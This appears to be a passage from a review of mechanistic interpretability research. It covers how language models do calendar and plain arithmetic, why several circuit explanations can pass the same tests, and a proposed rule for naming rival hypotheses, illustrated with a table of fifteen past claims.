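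The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One neuron with period 10 responds the same way to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seventeen hours after 16:00". Each neuron writes along the circle with the same period, and the outputs of each group add up to an arrow pointing towards the sum's position on that circle. For "four hours after 18:00", where the sum is 22, the arrow for period 5 points towards 2. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and setting just these two to zero shifted probability towards neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

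Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two values computed from the residual stream. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one value depends mainly on the starting point and the other on the offset. These neurons can multiply a function of the starting point by a function of the offset, which is the kind of product the Clock algorithm requires. On plain sums, though, both values depend on both numbers, so it is less clear how the model combines them.

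### How far the result goes

The patching experiments use learned subspaces, which can exaggerate an effect. This is less of a concern than usual here because Feucht and colleagues trained DAS within each task and never trained it to turn a month question into the number 14. They also patched whole activations within each calendar task and found that the answer emerged at about the same layer.

The evidence for weekdays is less clear. Patching weekday questions into sums gave numbers four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. Steering gave the most consistent results with Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge they don't understand this numbering. Because they chose it after seeing the results, the patches from weekdays are weaker evidence than those from months, though the 28 neurons clearly matter for both.

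They also didn't work out how the model converts 14 to February, and they tested only questions that count forwards. Their conclusion covers only Llama-3.1-8B, so it doesn't settle how Mistral 7B answers the same questions. It narrows the earlier claim about Llama, since the circle still represents the question's starting month but the model does most of the addition in another format.

Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, studied seven cyclic tasks in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including months, weekdays and musical notes. They found a small set of neurons for each task, removed one task's neurons while the model worked on another, and replaced them with activations from the first task. This restored more of the lost performance when both tasks moved the same number of steps in the same direction than when they didn't. The difference was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is full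 repair. They conclude that a circular arrangement doesn't show what operation a model performs on it. But activations from a task with a different shift also point to a different answer, so the repair may depend more on the answer they carry than on the operation.

The neurons for different tasks overlapped little in Qwen, unlike in Llama. This may be a real difference between the models, but Desai and Pendharkar used shifts of only one or two steps and selected neurons differently. They also did not test whether Qwen adds in base 10.

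### Heuristics and helices

Researchers also dispute how language models do plain addition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued that the models use a "bag of heuristics". In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each middle and late MLP layer were enough for most of the arithmetic. Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others because of properties such as an even first number. Each slightly raises the logits of some possible answers, and together they favour 158.

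The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into hand-defined types. Removing one type lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and did more harm on prompts that matched that type's pattern. Prompts that the model answered wrongly had more matching neurons than those it answered correctly, so a shortage of heuristics didn't explain the errors. However, the neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer on the prompts the model got wrong.

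Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a single algorithm instead. They described the representation of a number a as a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

helix(a) = C [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

The periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix C maps the nine resulting values into the residual stream. Patching this fitted helix into GPT-J raised the correct answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for its nine largest principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so these results are good evidence for the helical format.

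The evidence for the Clock algorithm is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix for a + b closely fits the activations at the last token, and took this as a sign that the model had rotated the helices of a and b. But any method that produces its answer in the same format would leave the same helix. They acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and that the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models they studied.

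The algorithmic and heuristic accounts largely describe the same neurons at different levels, although *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents them as opposing views. The wave cos(2π(n − 2)/5) peaks when the answer n is 2, 7, 12 and so on. Nikankin and colleagues would classify a neuron that follows this wave as a heuristic for remainders, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would treat it as part of a helix. A wave of period 100 has one broad peak among the numbers below 100, so it could look like a heuristic for a range. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues offer a third description, in which separate groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds. When they patched the units group from 261 + 512 into 347 + 231, the answer changed from 578 to 573. This result is also compatible with waves of period 10, which fix the last digit.

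The accounts disagree about how the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues describe a combination of unrelated rules with no single coherent algorithm, whereas in the Clock account, neurons must combine their outputs in a regular way. The groups that Feucht and colleagues found in layer 18 are evidence for regular organisation, at least for addition in Llama-3.1-8B. The heuristic account also covers other operations. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, and the helix did worse than principal components on the division and multiplication tasks that Kantamneni and Tegmark tried. A model could therefore add in an organised way but use looser rules for other operations. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) also notes that exact computation and heuristics may coexist in one model.

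Later work on shared neurons doesn't resolve this disagreement. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that Llama 3 models share important neurons across arithmetic problems written in symbols, words and Python code. When a model solved an addition or subtraction problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the first format to the second corrected over 97% of the errors. Both accounts allow for this result. The copied activations came from late layers, where the answer is already readable, so the patch may have supplied the answer itself. Periodic number representations are also common across models, but *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that they can function differently in different models.

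A more direct test is to replace each neuron's input with the wave that the Clock account assigns to it. Accuracy should hardly change if the waves describe everything that matters, but fall if irregular rules also matter. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried this on the most important neurons in GPT-J and kept roughly 75% of the performance those neurons gave with their real inputs. The waves therefore account for most of what these neurons contribute to addition. The rest could come from irregular heuristics or reflect an imperfect fit between the waves and the real inputs.

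## When several explanations pass the same tests, 2025 and 2026

Researchers could tell rotation from base-10 addition in Llama because the two methods predicted different numbers after the same patch. Other rival explanations make identical predictions for every test in use, so several can get perfect scores. This is a problem of identifiability. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine its value. If every measurement depends only on the sum of a and b, no number of measurements can distinguish a = 1 and b = 4 from a = 2 and b = 3. Two teams showed in 2025 that standard tests of mechanistic explanations can leave the same kind of ambiguity, even when researchers apply them correctly.

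### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried the field's two usual strategies. In the circuit-first strategy, researchers look for a subset of the network that gives the right outputs, then work out what its neurons compute. In the algorithm-first strategy, they start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps under patching, as in DAS.

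Eighty-five circuits in the network computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons that fitted the activations exactly. The algorithm-first strategy was tried with only two algorithms, and both passed. Together they had 159 perfect mappings onto the network's neurons.

| Inputs | Algorithm 1: at least one is 1 | Algorithm 1: not both are 1 | Algorithm 2: only the first is 1 | Algorithm 2: only the second is 1 | XOR |
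|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Algorithm 1 outputs 1 if both of its intermediate answers are 1, and algorithm 2 outputs 1 if either of its answers is 1. Suppose that while the network runs on (0, 1), the activations of the neurons assigned to "not both" are replaced with those from a run on (1, 1). Under algorithm 1, the output should change from 1 to 0. An algorithm gets a perfect score if every such prediction is correct for every pair of inputs. Both algorithms got perfect scores in the same network, so the test can't show which one the network uses.

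Not all of the competing explanations differ this much. Méloux and colleagues list the full results for another XOR network, where 4 of 56 candidate formulas passed. Two of the four use the same neurons, but one takes a neuron to mean "both inputs are 1" and the other "not both". This only swaps the labels 0 and 1, so few people would call the two formulas rival mechanisms.

In one circuit of that network, a neuron can stand for "not both" if activity above −0.003 counts as 1, or for "neither" if the cutoff is 0.321. Both readings fit because the neuron has at least three levels of activity, with the highest when neither input is 1 and the lowest when both are. Its activity falls as the number of 1s rises, which is the obvious way to describe it, but the study allowed only yes-or-no variables. The large counts are therefore partly a result of that limit. The limit doesn't account for the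 two algorithms in the table, because no relabelling turns "at least one" into "only the first".

Adding noise to the training inputs didn't remove the ambiguity. The average number of perfect circuits fell from 52.3 to 28.6, but the number of interpretations per circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400. Larger networks also had more explanations. However, XOR has only four possible inputs, so few experiments could distinguish between the explanations. A language model allows many more experiments but also contains many more possible circuits, and the counts from tiny networks don't show which effect is stronger.

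### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS looks for an algorithm's variables in linear subspaces of a network's activations. Causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, requires only a map between the network's states and the algorithm's under which matching interventions have matching effects. The map need not be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if it can be arbitrarily complex.

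Let φ be a reversible function that converts an activation into a new set of coordinates, some of which stand for one variable of the algorithm. To patch that variable, the researcher computes φ(h) for the target and source activations, copies the variable's coordinates from source to target, and applies φ⁻¹. In DAS, φ is a rotation. Sutter and colleagues proved that a φ with perfect results exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

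- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to assign separate ones to each of the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition lets φ act as a lookup table, because every input has its own activation. φ can write the right values of the algorithm's variables into their coordinates, whatever the network computes. After a patch, the coordinates may hold a combination that no input produces. The inverse map can send that combination to any activation that gives the output the algorithm predicts, and the third condition guarantees that one exists, so a perfect score can come entirely from the map.

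The theorem establishes only that such maps exist, so the researchers also tried to train them, using the indirect-object task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had a single variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. When the map was a reversible neural network, patching gave the predicted answer on 100% of held-out prompts in models with random weights. A linear map came close to 100% only in a fully trained model. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage of training.

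The random models can't do the task, so they violate the fifth condition. The reported score covers only patched runs, and anyone who first ran these models without patches would see that the algorithm doesn't describe them. The experiment shows that a complex map can supply the behaviour, but a careful researcher would be unlikely to publish the claim that the algorithm describes these models.

Sutter and colleagues repeated an experiment from the original DAS paper, in which a small network is trained to decide whether two pairs of items have the same relation, meaning that the items are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the score dropped sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network computes the comparisons. With nonlinear maps, the score was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location depended on the type of map.

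One algorithm, which copies the first item before comparing anything, stayed around 50% with every map. The researchers suspect their map was too small. So in practice, a complex map doesn't fit every algorithm the theorem covers.

A matched control would help here, as it does with large probes. The eight-layer map scored just as well on a network with random weights, so its score is no evidence about what training produced.

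### Different circuits, similar behaviour

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for one repeatedly and compare the results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt in their task contains six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and the model must supply the sixth. They used five conditions, drawing the words from one of four groups, ranging from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. They made three datasets for each condition and ran ACDC, an automatic method that removes every connection whose ablation barely changes the output, on each dataset in each model. This gave 75 circuits.

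In the smallest model, circuits from the same frequency group shared 79.5% of their combined connections, and circuits from different groups shared 76.3%. In the largest model, the figures were 38.5% and 36.6%. Without the same-group comparison, a researcher with one circuit for rare words and one for common words might have concluded that the model has two mechanisms. In the four larger models, a circuit's accuracy was on average only two or three percentage points lower on other groups than on its own.

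The averages hide one exception in the largest model. Circuits found on the two rarer groups of words scored 92.1% on the more common words, while circuits found on the more common words scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. Some circuits were therefore less complete than others, even if the mechanism was the same.

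Strict agreement between searches was also a poor guide to which connections matter. In the largest model, the connections found in all five conditions retained only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. In every model above 70 million parameters, using the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the lost accuracy. This would happen if several connections could do the same job and ACDC kept different ones each time.

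The scoring method can hide the problem. Many evaluations leave all of a component's outgoing connections intact if the circuit includes any of them. In the largest model, this rule raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points, although the search had not selected most of the extra connections that the rule kept.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two methods. The models had to copy from the prompt after one cue and use a memorised table after another. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two methods relied on different components. Circuits for the two methods shared only 21.1% of their connections, and the parts specific to one method didn't help with the other. Many circuit comparisons lack a useful control like this one.

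Finding that different circuits give the same answers doesn't fully justify the "one mechanism" in the paper's title, because the circuits may reach those answers in different ways. As further evidence, Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped activations between prompts with rare and common words, and the models above 70 million parameters gave the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. But this figure is for the layer where the swap worked best, which was late in every model, such as layer 23 of 24. By then the activation may already contain the answer, so the result is weak evidence of how the model found it. They also acknowledge that their results don't settle whether the model has several independent routes or one route that many circuits describe equally well.

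### Certified circuits

If a circuit depends on which examples the researcher used, one remedy is to keep only the parts that don't. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with any existing discovery method:

1. Make 1,000 random subsamples of the dataset, leaving out each example with probability p.
2. Find a circuit for each subsample.
3. Include a component if more than a share τ of these circuits contain it, and exclude it if more than τ omit it. Otherwise, abstain and leave it out of the final circuit.

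A guarantee follows from the subsampling. If someone changes r examples, a subsample leaves out all of them with probability pʳ, and the change then has no effect. A component's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If its share was above τ, it stays above one half as long as

pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

With the default image settings, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the condition holds for r = 1 but not for r = 2, so the guarantee covers only one added, removed or replaced image. The largest r reported is 59. Reaching it requires leaving out nearly 99% of the examples each time, so the dataset must be large.

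Anani and colleagues make the stronger claim that the decision does not change at all, but the formula does not ensure this. Suppose a method includes a component unless the dataset contains one odd picture. Without the picture, the component gets 100% of the votes. If the picture is added and appears in 40% of subsamples, the share drops to 60%. That is still a majority, but it is below 95%, so the method would abstain. A component certified as included can't become certified as excluded, but it can drop out of the circuit.

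In GPT-2 small, certified circuits for the indirect-object task used 12.9% of the connections, compared with 30.0% for the ordinary method, and both scored 100%. The measure used for images favours the circuits, because Anani and colleagues test a circuit for crocodiles only on pictures of crocodiles, and a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score perfectly. On one set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits in an image classifier scored 94% and the full model 7%. These circuits don't reproduce the model's behaviour, though they may isolate what it associates with a class.

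A different discovery method could also produce another circuit that is just as stable. If two connections are interchangeable and each appears in half of the searches, neither gets enough votes to be included, even though the model needs one of them. The certified GPT-2 circuits still solved their tasks, so any such omissions did not seriously impair them.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

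In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues borrowed the example for *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights and found several directions in its activations that correlated with whether the review was positive.

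Their simplest recommendation is to repeat every analysis on a network with random weights, as others have done with sparse autoencoders, and to treat the result as the null hypothesis. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. But they call it "a very low bar". A trained network can score higher than a random one under many different explanations, so the comparison doesn't show which is right.

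They therefore propose treating an explanation as an estimate. Before starting, the researcher specifies the questions that the explanation must answer and how much each one counts, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error. An explanation e then has the average error

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D is the measure of error. The problem is identifiable if only one of the allowed explanations has the lowest L, apart from harmless differences such as a rotation of the coordinates. Because researchers can ask only a limited number of questions, they should also report how uncertain the estimate is, for example by listing all the explanations that fit about equally well.

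The choice of tests can determine whether only one explanation survives. Suppose either of two heads, A and B, is enough for a task. If the only test is whether a circuit works when everything outside it is ablated, "A alone" and "B alone" both pass. A second test is to ablate only A. "A alone" predicts failure, but the model still succeeds using B. Ablating only B rules out "B alone" in the same way, which leaves "either A or B". The 2022 completeness test for the indirect-object circuit used ablations of this kind, and the circuit failed it.

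This approach also shows which claims are safe. The effect of ablating a given head on given prompts has one value, which anyone can measure. That value doesn't establish that the mechanism is located in that head, because another head may be able to do the same work. But the proposal is still mostly a plan. Méloux and colleagues tried only the comparison with random networks. Their framework also leaves the researcher to choose the questions and the allowed explanations, so two teams could each find a unique best explanation and still disagree.

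### Replies and what they cost

One reply is that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view in the XOR study, and the salmon paper adopts it. It is convincing for the XOR network, because the two algorithms agree on all four inputs and each correctly predicts the effects of patching its own neurons. Choosing between them therefore makes no practical difference.

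The drawback is more serious for a language model, because nobody can test every input. Two explanations may agree on all the tested prompts and differ on new ones, and a safety auditor needs to know about the new ones. Anyone who takes this view also can't claim to know which algorithm the model uses. A patch that works through a normally dormant pathway would count as a success, because it controls the output.

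Another reply is to limit the map, usually to linear functions. This blocks the trivial matches that Sutter and colleagues found, and their linear maps did fit better on trained models than on random ones. But it assumes that networks store the relevant variables linearly. If a network doesn't, the test may reject the right algorithm, and a researcher can't check the assumption with a method that depends on it. The limit also doesn't make the answer unique. The 159 mappings for XOR assigned variables to whole neurons, a stricter rule than allowing any linear direction, and two algorithms still fit.

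Preferring the simplest explanation has similar problems. In the XOR network with the full list of results, one circuit had 24 valid interpretations. They all use the same neurons and connections, so researchers can't choose between them by circuit size. Preferring small circuits can also exclude components that are really there, as when the 13-head circuit for the indirect-object task left out the backup heads. Training doesn't reward a network for having a simple description, so a researcher who chooses the simplest one needs other evidence that the network works that way.

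## Would naming the closest rival have caught the errors earlier?

Scientists in other fields have long advised researchers to test an explanation against named alternatives, not just collect evidence for it. Following that advice would probably have caught about a third of the errors covered so far. In about half the cases, nobody seems to have thought of the right rival, and in the rest, no test then in use could have distinguished the rival from the original claim.

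### From geology to neural networks

In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin warned that researchers come to love their own explanations as parents love a child. They dwell on facts that fit and neglect the rest. His remedy was to develop every reasonable explanation at once, so that none becomes the favourite.

Chamberlin also expected several explanations to be true at once. Geologists disagreed about whether rivers, glaciers or sagging of the Earth's crust had formed the basins of the Great Lakes. Chamberlin thought all three had contributed and wanted to know how much each had done.

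In *Strong Inference* (1964), the biophysicist Platt put more weight on ruling out explanations. He credited the rapid progress of molecular biology to a routine of listing the alternatives, devising an experiment whose outcomes would each exclude at least one, running it, and repeating with what remains. For example, the two strands of a DNA molecule might stay together or separate when a cell divides, and an isotope-labelling experiment showed that they separate. Critics have since objected that Platt idealised the fields he held up as models.

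Accepting one hypothesis and ruling out its rivals works less well for neural networks than it did for DNA, because a network can do the same job in more than one way. Othello-GPT seems to use both its internal representation of the board and some quicker way to find legal moves. A hypothesis and its named rival may both be partly right, so the test should also measure how much of the behavior each explains.

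Philosopher Deborah Mayo's *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) holds that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed a flaw, had there been one. A claim can score highly on a test that falls far short of this standard. Huang, Geiger and colleagues showed, for instance, that OpenAI's scoring of neuron labels used too few excerpts to reliably expose a label that was too broad.

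Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, applied similar ideas to neural networks by working through four versions of one hypothesis, from very weak to strong. The first is that neurons that respond to particular features are the "foundation" of a network's function, which is too vague to contradict. The second predicts only that such neurons exist, and the third predicts that ablating them lowers accuracy.

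The rival hypothesis named in the fourth version is that networks rely more on directions spread across many neurons than on single neurons. If single curve neurons matter, ablating one should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective it is for curves. The rival predicts that ablating a curve direction should reduce accuracy more than ablating single neurons. That comparison would still need to control for how much each ablation changes the activations, since removing a direction may change them more.

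### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Economists who make causal claims usually state the assumptions under which their data could reveal cause and effect. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want interpretability researchers to do the same. They think the abstract should say whether the claim is causal and, if so, what strategy supports it. The main text should list the assumptions, say what would count against each one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. For example, activation patching assumes that the patch doesn't work through a normally dormant pathway.

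Lin and Liu audited ten papers. None had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the score from the claim, and three more did so with caveats.

The audit is weaker evidence than these counts suggest. Lin and Liu picked the papers for the purpose, and one person coded them. A follow-up on 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but its two coders worked from abstracts and basic publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had one. Lin and Liu also record no test that could have counted against the indirect-object circuit, although Wang and colleagues had searched for sets of heads that broke their completeness criterion and reported finding some. Lin and Liu fault Wang and colleagues for not engaging with a concern about parallel pathways that Makelov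 and colleagues didn't raise until a year later.

Another proposal is to fix the standard of success in advance. Méloux and colleagues recount that psychologists began registering their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data after many published findings turned out to be false. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tried this with a two-layer transformer that has 104,448 parameters and tracks nested brackets. McCann set four numerical thresholds beforehand for how closely a specification of the network had to match the network's outputs, its weights, and the effects of patching and ablating its parts.

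The specification missed the output threshold by a factor of 1.74 and met the other three, but McCann acknowledges that meeting those three is weak evidence for it. The specification came from the trained weights, so the weights had to match. The patching threshold required a correlation above 0.99 between predicted and measured effects, and McCann's planned prediction method gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five networks. McCann switched to a method whose predictions are mathematically identical to the measured effects, apart from rounding, and the correlation rose above 0.9995.

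The thresholds were more useful when McCann applied the specification to networks trained from other random starting points, where the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. Looking for the reason led McCann to the paper's main finding, that such networks compute the same function in coordinates rotated relative to one another.

Two explanations can both clear a threshold. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, begin with such a pair, the matrix and coset accounts of networks trained on rearrangements. They propose comparing explanations by qualities that philosophers of science regard as signs of truth. The three most important for choosing between rivals are simplicity, success on data that weren't available when someone devised the explanation, and being "hard to vary". An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

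log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k measures complexity. Adding an exception for every awkward result improves the fit but also raises k.

New predictions did the most to distinguish the rival accounts of the rearrangement networks. Only the coset account gave a reason to expect neurons whose inputs barely vary within a coset, and Stander and colleagues found such neurons. Simplicity is harder to use because the different measures of it that Ayonrinde and Jaburi list can rank the same explanations differently. Few published explanations are precise enough to assign a probability to the data.

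Lee and colleagues ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. One of their examples shows how naming a rival can suggest a test. Suppose a neuron in a translation model is active whenever the model chooses the Spanish masculine "el" for a doctor. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man a doctor, the neuron may be detecting doctors or men. Someone who had named both possibilities would naturally try sentences about female doctors and about men with other jobs.

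### Fifteen claims and their rivals

Rival hypotheses look obvious in hindsight, so a control counts as known in the table below only if someone had published it, for the same or a similar method, before the claim appeared. The effort figures are rough estimates based on what the later tests involved.

| Claim | Closest rival | Could someone have named it then? | Discriminating test | Rough cost | Verdict |
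|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few neurons express each fact (2021) | The method finds neurons that affect word choice of any kind | Yes, by analogy with probes | Apply the method to grammar | One more run of the method | Known control skipped |
| CCS finds what a model treats as true (2022) | It finds the most prominent feature | Yes, the paper discussed other truth-like features | Add a random word to each prompt | New prompts and small probes | Known control skipped |
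| A circuit keeps 87% of GPT-2's logit difference (2022) | The figure depends on the ablation | Yes | Repeat with other ablations | More runs of a small model | Known control skipped |
| High-scoring labels say what neurons detect (2023) | The labels are too broad or too narrow | Yes, since 2021 | Try new text that fits the label | Queries to a language model | Known control skipped |
| Well-labelled SAE latents are features the model learned (2023–24) | Words alone give latents that are easy to label | Yes, since 2018 | Train an SAE on a randomised network | As much as the first SAE | Known control skipped |
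| Othello-GPT's board is nonlinear (2022) | It is linear in "mine" and "theirs" | Possibly | Relabel the discs and retrain the probe | Hours | Rival not thought of |
| Successful edits confirm where a fact is stored (2022) | Middle layers are a good place to write any fact | Possibly | Compare tracing with editing, fact by fact | Thousands of edits | Rival not thought of |
| Induction heads supply most in-context learning (2022) | Other heads do most few-shot tasks | Unlikely | Ablate each type, sparing the other | Ablations in a dozen models | Rival not thought of |
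| The hidden layer multiplies matrices (2023) | It counts cosets | Unlikely | Examine the neurons' inputs | No new training | Rival not thought of |
| Clock and Pizza networks use different algorithms (2023) | Their first layers share one geometry | Unlikely | Plot all neurons of one frequency | Minutes, on released models | Rival not thought of |
| The model uses any learned direction that works when patched (2023) | The patch opens a dormant pathway | Unlikely | Patch the whole activation too | A few runs per prompt pair | Rival not thought of |
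| Models rotate around a circle of months (2024, tentative) | They add in base 10, then convert | Yes | Patch a month question into a plain sum | Training DAS on two tasks | Rival not thought of |
| An accurate probe reveals what a model encodes (2018) | The probe learned the task | Yes | Give each word a random label | One more probe | Tests could not separate them |
| Three steps are the whole induction mechanism (2021) | The same steps use further inputs | Yes | Resample every path together | A new method and many runs | Tests could not separate them |
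| A perfect patching score identifies the algorithm (2023) | Another algorithm scores the same | Yes, in principle | None, if both agree on every input | – | Tests could not separate them |

### Controls that researchers already had

The clearest skipped control is testing SAEs on a random network. Adebayo and colleagues had randomised networks to check saliency maps in 2018, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had found convincing patterns along random directions in 2021. Bricken and colleagues compared trained and random one-layer transformers in 2023. The trained network scored higher, which may be why others didn't repeat the comparison on larger models. Heap and colleagues later did, and found that the scores overlapped.

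OpenAI's neuron labels are nearly as clear a case, since Bolukbasi and colleagues had advised two years earlier that researchers test labels on several datasets. In their work on CCS, Burns and colleagues raised the possibility that other features behave like truth, but they didn't plant a competing feature to see which one the probe would find. Their own data were enough to show that PCA did almost as well.

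The other two placements are less certain. Control tasks for probes were two years old when Dai and colleagues published their knowledge neurons, but applying the idea to neurons was not an obvious step. For the indirect-object circuit, researchers already used more than one kind of ablation, but nobody had shown how much the choice could change the score until Miller and colleagues varied the details.

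The table omits the three-step algorithm for the same task because Wang and colleagues had already run the test that could distinguish it from its rival, using prompts in which both names repeat. But they didn't name a rival, and they presented the increase in errors as a successful prediction. If they had stated the alternative, that repetition only shifts attention by degrees, the same results would have counted partly against their algorithm.

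### Rivals that nobody had thought of

Requiring researchers to name a rival doesn't help if they name the wrong one. Li and colleagues could easily have trained a linear probe on "mine" and "theirs". But anyone asked in 2022 for the closest rival to their claim would probably have said that the probe, not the model, had computed the board, and Li and colleagues had already tested that. Similarly, function-vector heads appeared in print a year after the induction-heads paper, and the coset account began when someone noticed that the neurons' inputs took only a few distinct values.

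Learned directions are a borderline case. Researchers could already patch whole activations when DAS appeared, so comparing that effect with the effect of patching a single direction would have taken little extra work. But until Makelov and colleagues described how a patch can activate a dormant pathway, it was natural to read a larger effect from the single direction as a sign that the method had isolated the concept.

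The rule would have had its best chance of working on the month questions. Many people would add 6 to 8 and convert 14 to February, and DAS was already a year old in 2024. There was also less to correct, since Engels and colleagues had only suggested that models might rotate.

Other researchers found several of these rival hypotheses because they had access to the same networks. Nanda used Li's released Othello-GPT weights, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used the published Clock and Pizza models. For errors like these, releasing the weights probably helps more than adding a paragraph about alternatives.

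### Tests that could not tell the explanations apart

In two cases, researchers knew the rival hypothesis but lacked a test for it. In 2018 they already suspected that a probe might learn a task for itself, but control tasks, which measure this directly, came a year later. Redwood Research noted that researchers had mostly evaluated explanations with ad hoc methods. Causal scrubbing then made it possible to test all the steps of the induction account together.

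A better test doesn't always exist. Platt pointed out that Bohr's and Schrödinger's theories of the atom predict exactly the same Rydberg constant, a number that describes the light hydrogen gives off, so measuring it more precisely can't decide between them. Causal scrubbing likewise can't distinguish hypotheses that give the same output for every input, according to *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*.

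Sometimes a different kind of experiment can distinguish rival hypotheses. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. The XOR network has only four inputs, and both algorithms fit all the patching results for them. Unless someone finds an experiment that distinguishes the two algorithms, the accurate report is that both fit.

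### A short reporting rule

The skipped controls suggest a rule that would fit in half a page of a paper:

1. State the claim, and say whether it concerns information, importance, a role or an algorithm.
2. Name the closest rival that the results don't exclude.
3. Before running the test, say which result would favour the rival.
4. Apply the same procedure to a matched control, and report both scores together.
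5. Repeat the test with another reasonable choice of data, ablation or measure.
6. Reword the claim to fit the results.

Here is how it would have applied to CCS, using results that came out later.

| Line | CCS |
|---|---|
| Claim | A probe trained without labels finds the direction that represents truth (a role) |
| Closest rival | It finds whichever feature is most prominent in the activations |
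| Result that would favour the rival | With a random word added to each prompt, the probe identifies the word |
| Matched control | PCA on the same pairs, which ignores the logic of negation, is 97–98% as effective |
| Other data | On film reviews ending in "Banana" or "Shed", accuracy on sentiment falls to 50% |
| Reworded claim | If no other feature is more prominent, the probe often separates right answers from wrong ones |

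Burns and colleagues could have tested the PCA hypothesis on their own data. The test with random words needed new prompts and new probes, but that is little work compared with an evaluation on ten datasets. Their most surprising result would have stayed in the paper, because neither rival hypothesis explains why misleading examples lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy but not the probe's.

The rule would have missed the subtler problem that a probe can track the opinion of a character in the prompt, because Farquhar and colleagues had to think of that possibility before anyone could name it as a rival. Readers also have to take line 3 on trust unless researchers post their prediction with a date.

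### Objections to the rule

The philosopher Kyle Stanford gives the most general reason to doubt any list of rivals. As Votsis summarises *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford argues that scientists throughout history have failed to think of theories that the evidence supported about as well as the accepted ones. Seven of the fifteen claims in the table fit this pattern, though on a much smaller scale.

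Stanford accepts that ruling out alternatives works when people can list the relevant ones, as they usually can in everyday life. They can often do so for narrow claims about a network, too. For example, an attention head may affect the output directly, through one particular later head, or both ways, and path patching can measure the direct effect. But nobody can list all the algorithms that a large model might be using. Stanford's argument is therefore a better reason to make narrower claims than to stop naming rivals.

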